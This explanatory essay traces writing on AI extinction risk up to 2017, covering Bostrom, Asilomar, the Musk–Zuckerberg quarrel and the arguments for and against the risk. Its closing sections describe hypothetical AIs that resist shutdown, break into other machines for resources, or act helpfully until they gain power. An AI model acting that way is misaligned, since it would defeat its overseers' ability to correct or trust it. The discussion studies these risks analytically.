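# The 2017 writing on AI extinction risk and how it drew researchers into AI safety careers

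## What was AI extinction risk taken to mean before 2017, and who took it seriously?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. People who worry about it usually have in mind a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking, whose goals differ from ours and whose makers can no longer correct it. For most of the twentieth century, the idea appeared mostly in science fiction and in passing remarks by a few mathematicians. In 2014 and 2015 it appeared in bestselling books and popular blogs, and over the following years some readers left other careers to work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

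Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in a 2002 article. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes existential risks as the ways humanity could go prematurely extinct or lose its long-term potential. A permanent, machine-run world tyranny would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Philosophers were often discussing both kinds of risk, though newspaper headlines tended to be about extinction.

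### From Good to the first institutes

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that computers would probably become more intelligent than their inventors, and that people should then expect the machines to take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them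 how to keep it under control.

Much of the later worry is about that proviso. Good himself may have held the idea loosely. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who knew him, recalled that Good called many of his ideas "partly baked", and Horvitz was struck to see outsiders studying this one like scripture, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015).

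No one founded an organisation around the idea for thirty-five years. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Its stated mission was at first to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, and the emphasis later moved to reducing the danger from an unfriendly one. The debt to Good is plain in a later paper by Yudkowsky on how fast a self-improving machine might grow, which opens with Good's 1965 paragraph.

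Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the seed grant could pay a few people for three years. Sandberg, an early hire who later wrote the institute's closing report, remembers three salaried researchers besides the director. They sometimes took on work they thought less relevant for the money, and their first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or under £200,000 a year.

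In November 2006 the institute also helped start a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, with Robin Hanson, a professor and one of the institute's research associates. Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well that became an important place for discussing AI safety.

Bostrom, Sandberg and the Singularity Institute's main founder had all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of the 1990s whose members hoped that technology would abolish disease, ageing and death. They were at first enthusiastic about superintelligence, and in 2015 Bostrom called his background "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". This shared background helps explain why they were thinking about superintelligence when most computer scientists were not, but it also made them easy to dismiss.

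AI was at first only one of the institute's interests. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks, including chapters on engineered diseases, nanotechnology and AI. The AI chapter kept growing until he moved it into a separate file. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

### Why effective altruists took it up

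Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose the causes, donations and careers that do the most good. In one of its key early papers, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord showed that some health programmes in poor countries achieve many orders of magnitude more per pound than others, so a donor who doesn't compare them could lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to look for neglected causes, including odd ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism shared office space with Bostrom's institute, and Ord worked with both. Sandberg writes that the two groups influenced each other. Effective altruists picked up the idea of existential risk from the institute, and the institute began to choose research topics by their counterfactual effect, the difference its work would make compared with what would have happened anyway.

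Some effective altruists also took up longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If a life matters equally whenever it is lived, and the future could hold vastly more people than the present, then protecting that future outweighs nearly everything else. Khatchadourian gives a version of Bostrom's calculation, which assumes a one per cent chance that enormous numbers of digital minds will flourish across the universe. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times the value of a billion present-day lives.

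Bostrom gets an expected gain of 10²⁰ lives by multiplying the chance that the good future is possible (0.01) by the number of lives in it and the reduction in risk (10⁻²⁰). This requires the good future to contain about 10⁴² lives, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on a guess about how many minds the universe could one day hold. With a future of ten billion people, the same reduction in risk would save far less than one life in expectation.

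Bostrom knew of this difficulty and discussed it in a 2009 paper on "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for cases where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to require an absurd choice. Sandberg concedes that the problem bears on whether it is rational to study the more exotic existential risks. But a reader could worry about AI without relying on the cosmic sum or caring about digital minds. Bostrom also thought it reasonable to take seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within the lifetime of people now alive. On that view the reader's own life was at stake, and hardly anyone was working on AI risk.

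### A bestseller, a blog and a conference

Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their protector and to work out how to tame it only after they have found an egg. The rest is dense analytic philosophy, and the book's success was a surprise. It made the *New York Times* bestseller list. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that it had placed in the top 25 for nonfiction e-books, ahead of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that week. A ranking for one week in one format is a poor guide to how many people bought the book, let alone finished it.

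Who read *Superintelligence* probably mattered more. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it too. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it in the academic journal *Futures*. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits it more than any other book with moving AI safety from "silly" to "serious". That judgement carries some weight because the article doubts the doom case, but it is one writer's impression a decade later, and much besides the book contributed to the change.

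Some of that help came from Tim Urban, who writes long illustrated explainers on his blog, Wait But Why. He published the first part of *The AI Revolution* (2015) on 22 January. It had about 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second part, "Our Immortality or Extinction", appeared. No sound count of readers exists. Y Combinator (2018), a start-up investor that interviewed Urban for its podcast, claimed that people had read his posts "millions of times", but that figure also includes his posts on Musk and on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no aliens).

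People already in the field welcomed Urban's two posts. Luke Muehlhauser, who had written introductions to AI risk himself, thought they were probably among the most-read on the subject since Ray Kurzweil's book on the coming "singularity" a decade earlier. He generally agreed with Urban but corrected some details. Urban had claimed that the world changed more between 1985 and 2015 than in the previous thirty years, which Muehlhauser called heavily debated. This mattered because Urban had used the claim to make fast change ahead feel natural. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended the series as "a perfect primer for the layperson" on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 with ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

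That same January, the Future of Life Institute held a closed-door conference in Puerto Rico. The host, MIT physicist Max Tegmark, brought together AI researchers, legal scholars and people from the small AI safety community. These groups rarely met, and at least one person who advised Tegmark seems to have expected a tense meeting.

Some years before the Puerto Rico meeting, Horvitz organised one at Asilomar in California, after AI's main professional association had elected him president in 2007. The researchers there were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who helped to run the panel on long-term questions, told Khatchadourian that the group found the idea interesting but academic, and thought it was not going to happen. The Puerto Rico meeting, by contrast, ended with an open letter that many prominent researchers signed.

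The letter called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". A person worried about driverless cars could sign that as readily as a person worried about extinction, and Khatchadourian found that most researchers who had begun to take an interest were thinking about privacy, unemployment and weapons. The signatures are good evidence that safety had become a respectable topic, but weak evidence that the signatories expected AI to cause human extinction.

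Musk then pledged ten million dollars for academic research on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (2015) credits the conference with helping to launch the programme. Researchers who might have laughed at such funding a few years earlier now applied for it. Bostrom's institute helped to evaluate the proposals, and its own researchers received 1.8 million dollars in the first round, according to Sandberg.

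### Why most AI researchers were unmoved

The most common reason for dismissing the risk was that such AI seemed far off. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Another leading researcher, whom Khatchadourian does not name, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Systems of the day could barely guide a robot to open a door. Funding for the field had also collapsed more than once after early promises failed, and researchers had learned to work on vision or speech as separate problems and to treat building a mind as a subject for fiction.

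Some objections were more basic than timing. Sceptics at Asilomar pointed out that nobody fully understands what intelligence is. Good had treated intelligence as a quantity that better design could keep raising, but a machine might also need to gather knowledge through slow experience, and no programmer had ever written code that could substantially improve itself. Jaron Lanier, a technology writer at Microsoft, thought the idea was religion in disguise. Bostrom partly agreed, saying that cranks had long occupied the subject and that serious academics did not want to be mistaken for them.

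The disagreement was sometimes narrow. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", agreed that the field would one day face these questions. But he did not think anyone could work on them productively yet, and he asked to see evidence.

From about 2010, deep learning, a method in which layered networks find patterns in large amounts of data, began to beat records that researchers had spent years approaching in small steps. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. That may well have been true, but his forecast had been about describing images.

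The public saw a much bigger example in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had expected such a win to take another decade. The match therefore weakened the argument that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about, or at least people's confidence in it. It did not affect the other objections, because AlphaGo could only play Go, and its victory gave no evidence that a machine would redesign itself or resist its makers.

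It is harder to establish how many people the match led to worry. The *Timeline of AI safety* does not mention it in its summary of 2016. The highlights it lists for that year are the funder Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area, the opening of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which it calls a landmark.

The field these events helped build was tiny. The same chronology's summaries name about ten organisations founded by the end of 2016 that worked on AI safety in some form. That count is generous, since it includes OpenAI, which mainly built AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which also studied other catastrophes. The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two oldest on the list, had not yet started its AI governance programme. Its members had begun attending and publishing at AI conferences,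 partly because practitioners still doubted that AI safety had any real science in it.

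## What was written about it in 2017, and was it a wave?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought together people who worried about AI and many of the people who were building it. The meeting was a sequel to the institute's Puerto Rico conference and took place at Asilomar, where Horvitz's sceptical panel had met about eight years earlier. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, says 150 people took part.

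### Asilomar and its principles

The guests were much more prominent than the size of the field would suggest. *Beneficial AI 2017*, the organisers' own account (Conn, 2017), lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Google's co-founder Larry Page, Musk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several leading effective altruists, including Toby Ord, also came. So did some of the doubters. Oren Etzioni sat on a panel about how to build human-level AI, and Tomaso Poggio is in the group photograph.

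Before the main conference, the institute held a two-day workshop for its grant winners. Most of the talks were technical, but one panel was about how to educate and mentor AI safety researchers, so the organisers were already thinking about where the next recruits would come from. Musk, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, helped pay for the event.

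The meeting's best-known product was a list of 23 principles for AI research. Before the meeting, the organisers collected existing proposals, condensed them and surveyed the attendees. At Asilomar, small groups debated the wording and sometimes produced rival versions of the same principle, and then everyone voted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

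That threshold favours wording that few people object to. Only five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall under "longer-term issues"; the others deal with matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and the use of AI in courts. Principle 21 comes closest to addressing extinction. It calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who thought the expected impact was close to zero could still sign it.

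Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles with reservations. He agreed with principle 19 that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he thought the wording hinted that superhuman AI was coming soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people. His comment helps in interpreting the signatures because it shows an AI researcher endorsing the text while rejecting the worry that had led the organisers to hold the meeting.

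The institute's page shows 5,720 signatures. The encyclopaedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides that total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, so Belfield's (2020) claim in *Activism by the AI Community* that "several thousand AI researchers" signed looks too high. Belfield also reports more than 8,000 signatures for the open letter that came out of Puerto Rico two years earlier.

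Press coverage was more dramatic than the principles themselves. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* takes its title from the headline of a story on the technology site Gizmodo. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, told Gizmodo that the exercise had been hard because the field had "no cohesive identity". AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* records a state resolution, proposed six years after the conference, that backed the principles as guiding values for AI policy.

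### Musk, Zuckerberg and the press

Newspaper readers were more likely to encounter the subject through Elon Musk than through a list of principles. In March *Vanity Fair* published a long feature by Maureen Dowd about his campaign against the "A.I. apocalypse", the phrase used in the headline. Fortune (2017) recommended the feature to readers of its technology newsletter for understanding Musk's motives, and noted that he had put millions into OpenAI and was urging other technology billionaires to be careful.

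Dowd had already written about Musk and fears of AI for a very large audience nearly three years before her 2017 feature. Her July 2014 *New York Times* column, *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, 2014), went from a television film about airborne sharks to her worries about "rampaging robots", and from there to Musk. The 2017 feature was longer and better informed.

On 15 July Musk took his warning to the National Governors Association, telling US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation in a way that car accidents or faulty drugs were not. Governments usually regulate an industry after something has gone wrong, and he thought this would be too late with AI. Morris (2017) reported the session for *Fortune* in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*.

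He also argued that companies could not simply restrain themselves, because if one slowed down to make its system safe, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. A regulator could make every team pause at once, so that no single company fell behind by being careful. This argument applies whether the danger is extinction or something smaller.

Musk was less clear when he told the governors about the danger itself. He predicted that robots would take over every kind of work, then imagined an AI that uses hacked accounts and fake news to start a war and push up defence companies' share prices. He did not explain how such a war would kill everyone, and AI took up only a small part of an hour that also covered driverless cars and space travel.

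Eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions in a live video (Rappler). A viewer who had just watched an interview with Musk asked him about AI (World Economic Forum, 2017). Zuckerberg replied that he was "really optimistic", did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and thought they were in some ways "pretty irresponsible" (Rappler). On Tuesday Musk tweeted that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg posted again the same day and mentioned a prize that a Facebook AI paper had just won. Fortune (2017) took this as a hint that he understood the subject well enough.

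The quarrel made headlines around the world, and probably more people learned from it that rich technologists disagreed about AI than could have learned it from any essay. But it gave them very little basis for deciding who was right, because neither man set out a chain of reasoning that the other could attack. A reader who wanted one would have had to go to Bostrom or Urban.

### A book and a film

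Knopf published Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on 29 August 2017 and sent him on a tour of five American cities, according to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*. Tegmark, who had hosted both the Puerto Rico and the Asilomar conferences, wrote for people with no background in the subject. He calls bacteria Life 1.0, because their bodies and behaviour come from evolution. Humans are Life 2.0, since they can learn new behaviour but cannot redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign both its behaviour and its body.

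Much of the book describes possible futures, and extinction is only one of them. In some, people live comfortably alongside superintelligent machines or under their rule. Tegmark dismissed the tabloid picture of rampaging robots, but he warned of a surveillance state so powerful that nobody could overthrow it, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. The *Kirkus* review on LibraryAware calls the book expert "but often wildly speculative".

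*Life 3.0* sold well for a book of this kind but was not a sensation. It spent two weeks on the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list, peaking at number eleven, according to the Bestseller Observatory's *LIFE 3.0*. Barack Obama named it among his favourite books of 2018, which must have brought it some readers who would never have picked up *Superintelligence*.

In November the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short drama in which swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them with explosive charges. They showed it in Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it spread quickly online. Belfield lists "viral videos" like this among the methods of the campaign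 to ban such weapons, alongside open letters and private talks with diplomats.

*Slaughterbots* is about a different danger from AI extinction, though it often appears in lists of AI doom material. Its drones do exactly what the people who launched them want. They need no general intelligence and have no goals of their own, and the film's remedy is a treaty. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who campaigned on the issue, had made a similar point in comments on the Asilomar principles that the Future of Life Institute published in January, saying that armies would be fielding "stupid AI". Nothing in the film's plot gives viewers a reason to read about superintelligence, though some might well have gone on to do so.

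### What the researchers published

Most of the year's technical writing had a far smaller audience. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an annual review comparing AI safety organisations for donors began in 2016. For the second edition, in December 2017, the reviewer read through the year's papers and compared each organisation's output with its spending. The reviewer disclosed being a donor with friends at several of the organisations, so the verdicts are those of a well-informed supporter.

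Organisations working on AI extinction risk had small budgets in 2017. MIRI, the largest one working only on this risk, spent about $1.9 million that year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had an annual budget of about £750,000, and the reviewer guessed that a little under half of it went on AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies several kinds of disaster, spent about $117,000, and AI Impacts, a small forecasting group, had a budget of about $60,000. Counting only the AI share of the Centre's budget, the total was roughly $2.5 million. This leaves out the Future of Humanity Institute, which asked the reviewer not to include it in the comparison.

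The reviewer discussed MIRI the most and gave it a mixed verdict. Its researchers were working on the mathematics of agents that can reason about themselves and one another, which the reviewer thought nobody else would do if MIRI stopped. But much of this work appeared on MIRI's own forum, in pieces that outsiders could hardly judge, and MIRI's 2017 looked weaker than its 2016 by published papers alone. The reviewer rated the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute well because it had produced so much on so little money, including a survey of every known project that aimed to build general AI. The reviewer donated significant sums to these two and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, whose survey asking AI researchers when machines would outperform people was among the year's most discussed papers.

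Some of the work the reviewer admired most came from organisations that weren't asking for donations. Russell's group at Berkeley had studied a robot with an off switch. If the robot is unsure what its owner wants, and the owner reaches for the switch, that is evidence that switching off is better, so the robot has a reason to allow it. The reviewer liked the papers but doubted that the result would hold if the robot was badly wrong about what people want.

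The reviewer's possible favourite was "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. In their experiments, people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better clip. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward that the first program tried to earn. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies later used to train chatbots. In November DeepMind published "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of simple environments for testing, for instance, whether a program will let people interrupt it.

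Papers of this sort looked like ordinary machine learning, and an ordinary researcher in the field could build on them. The reviewer counted about 95 papers that took up problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that had turned the worry into experiments. Many would have been worth writing for other reasons. One, on teaching a program by imitation without letting it stray too far from an expert, seemed to the reviewer to owe as much to earlier work on driverless cars as to "Concrete Problems". So 95 is a count of papers on safety-related problems, and the number of authors who feared extinction must have been smaller.

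The reviewer was also wary of popular writing, and thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers with good technical work. In the reviewer's view, public campaigns could make the field look cranky, and demands for regulation could turn researchers against it. Musk was taking nearly the opposite approach that summer.

Some writing fell between the two audiences. Yudkowsky published an essay in October arguing that no "fire alarm" would warn people before general AI arrived, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, published articles on how to enter the field. Sceptics, some of them in the field, wrote for the same general readers. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" in April. The roboticist Rodney Brooks followed in the autumn with "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", as did François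 Chollet, a researcher at Google, with "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", to which Yudkowsky wrote a long reply within days. In December the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed that Silicon Valley's fear of a ruthless machine actually described its own companies.

In December 2018, the mainstream news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", an introduction that people could send to a friend. It appeared in Future Perfect, a new section that drew heavily on effective altruism. Piper explained the subject through a series of plain questions, including why anyone would expect a machine to do harm and what researchers were doing about it. Unlike the reports on Musk, the article did not depend on a celebrity's opinion. Most of the field's new institutions had started before it came out, so it can't have caused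 them.

### Was it a wave?

If 2017 was a wave, there should be more writing about AI extinction risk from that year than from the years on either side, or at least more people reading it. The best count of press coverage comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Horvitz and Stanford's Ethan Fast. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and pulled out the paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots.

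This left more than 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers read each one and marked how much it was about AI, whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, and which hopes and fears from a list it contained. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed one of the listed fears, "loss of control".

They found that the newspaper's coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009 and that optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the subject labels most closely tied to AI articles between 2010 and 2015, but it does not appear on their sample lists for earlier periods.

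These figures are based on only 231 mentions of losing control that the workers marked over thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked that rule on a different topic, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs were mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree removed the mistakes but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it over comments about AI on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. The fear of losing control rose there as well.

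So the rise before 2017 looks real, though its exact size is uncertain. But the data stop in mid-2016, and there seems to be no year-by-year count of articles, papers or searches about AI extinction risk that includes 2017. A count of everything written about AI would not show whether there was a wave, because the whole subject was growing. Articles about extinction could have multiplied in 2017 while making up a smaller share of what people read.

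The rougher evidence suggests that popular interest peaked before 2017. *Superintelligence*, Urban's posts, the warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking, and the first open letter all date from 2014 and 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), tens of thousands of people signed or supported its two letters of 2015, one on beneficial AI and the other on autonomous weapons. Fewer than six thousand signed the 2017 principles. Signatures are a poor measure of interest, since people can add them for years and a ban on autonomous weapons is easier to support than 23 principles, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with a public surge in 2017.

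*Timeline of AI safety* gives a similar account. In its summary, AI safety gained mainstream attention in 2014 and continued to do so in 2015 and 2016. The summary for 2017 is mostly about funding. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, two new grant-making funds opened, and people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency donated to MIRI. The OpenAI grant was about twelve times what the four organisations in the donor's comparison were spending on AI risk in a year, although OpenAI was also building AI. This is one chronology's selection of highlights, and it was meant to include most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so funding was always likely to feature prominently.

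The donor who reviewed the year's research, and had done the same in 2016, thought, however, that interest in AI safety had increased greatly over the previous twelve months. The donor was paying close attention and may well have been right about researchers, but could not tell whom to credit for the increase. The donor also noticed it mainly among academics and people at AI companies, who had more reason to be moved by AlphaGo or a research grant than by a magazine feature.

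"Wave" is therefore a poor word for the popular writing of 2017. The general public had encountered the idea two or three years earlier, and the best-known texts of 2017 mostly repeated it to new readers. The options open to a convinced reader changed more that year, since there was now more career advice, more money and a body of technical papers that an ordinary computer scientist could respect. Urban's posts were also still free to read in 2017, and someone who applied for a job in AI safety that year may have been acting on an argument they first read in 2015.

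## What were the arguments, and do they hold up?

The chain of reasoning missing from Musk and Zuckerberg's quarrel already existed. Philosophers and computer scientists had put it together over the previous ten years, mostly in academic papers. It has five premises:

1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence.
2. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
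3. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and to gain resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
4. People find it hard to specify what they want, so the goal they give a machine may differ from the one they meant.
5. A mistake with a machine much more capable than its makers may be irreversible.

Together, these claims imply that people could build a superintelligence for some harmless purpose and die as a side effect, even if the machine hated no one and never became conscious.

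The argument works only if all five premises are true. If someone gives each one an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. So a person can have real doubts about every premise and still think the danger is large, but anyone who is confident that one premise is false can ignore the rest.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

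Good's 1965 argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can have more of. Kelly (2017) thought this was the basic mistake. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

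Kelly also argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine built to do everything would do each thing worse than a specialised machine. After two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. He expected the same of thinking machines, and imagined hundreds of strange new kinds of mind, none better than people at everything.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, answers Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, which are separate skills. But every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, and so is plainly better at the job. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person without there being a single scale of intelligence. The post also accepts part of Kelly's view. If intelligence consists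 of many skills, machines will probably overtake people in one skill after another, and there may be no particular day on which they become more intelligent than people.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is weaker than it looks. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that many of the limits on human thinking come from biology. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on food, while a data centre has neither limit and can hold many specialised programs.

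Kelly's best argument was about speed. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. Nobody can cure cancer just by thinking about it, since someone has to run experiments on living cells, and the experiments can only go as fast as the cells do. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly thought that inventing better minds would also take a lot of trial and error. If he was right, an intelligence explosion would be much slower than Good's readers tended to imagine.

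That doesn't refute the first premise, which only requires machines to surpass people eventually. But it does mean that people might have years to notice something going wrong. Kelly put the chance of a superhuman AI above zero and agreed that engineers should try to give machines values that match ours. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some attention but is no reason to change the direction of a whole field. So he and Bostrom disagreed partly about how likely the danger was and partly about how much attention it deserved.

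### Why intelligence need not bring good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an intelligent machine might destroy the world even if it knew better. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This addresses many people's first reaction to the argument for AI extinction risk, which is that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to destroy the world.

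Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A system with that skill can use it for anything, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi forever. He thought a machine with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with human values.

Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. Bostrom's argument is compatible with this view. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning. A machine could likewise lack whatever makes moral facts compelling and still be much better than people at achieving its aims.

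The orthogonality thesis is a good answer to the idea that intelligence will take care of morality, but it establishes less than readers sometimes think. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't address how easy each would be to build. Engineers train systems on human examples and keep the ones that people like using, which ought to make some goals much more likely than others. We can't infer from the thesis how likely a particular machine is to have bad goals.

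In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang was unconvinced by the idea of a highly intelligent machine with a foolish goal. He took up an example that Musk had given to *Vanity Fair*, of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a machine could solve problems no human could, yet never step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. He called this ability "insight". He said corporations also lack it, because markets reward them for growing whatever the consequences, and concluded that technologists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

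The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He pointed out that similarity between two things does not show that one of them is unreal. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because the technology billionaires had started worrying about AI later than others.

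Some of Alexander's readers complained that he had only shown Chiang's reasoning to be bad, and had given no reason to think that an AI would do harm. Alexander answered that he would respond to a direct argument if Chiang made one. But Chiang had made at least a short one. He wrote that the idea of superintelligence was so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spent all its time proving obscure theorems. The reply is the instrumental convergence thesis, which gives a reason to worry even about the mathematician.

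Chiang's comparison also supports orthogonality, though he doesn't seem to have intended that. A company consists entirely of people who understand what others care about, and it can still pursue money at others' expense. Alexander similarly argued that Facebook's staff all know people value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Chiang wanted governments to regulate large technology companies, and someone who feared superintelligence could easily have agreed.

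### Why a chess machine might resist its owner

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, used a chess-playing robot to explain instrumental convergence before it had that name. He gave the example in a March 2008 talk and published the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, in 2009. The robot's only goal is to play chess, and it can predict the effects of its actions. Omohundro said it would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. It couldn't play if somebody turned it off, so it has a reason to stop them. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines.

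None of this requires a fear of death. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper Omohundro based the talk on, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people don't have an urge to file their tax returns, but most file because not filing gets in the way of other things they want.

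Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that would help with nearly any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine with a modest final goal might keep acquiring resources. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as checking had no downside. Chiang's mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers, and those computers would need land and electricity that people were using.

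He also described a danger for anyone who tests such a machine. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which depends on people for its electricity, has every reason to be helpful. If it later became able to calculate more digits by getting rid of people, its behaviour would change at once, although its goal had stayed the same. Its owners would have learned very little from years of good conduct about what it would do with more power.

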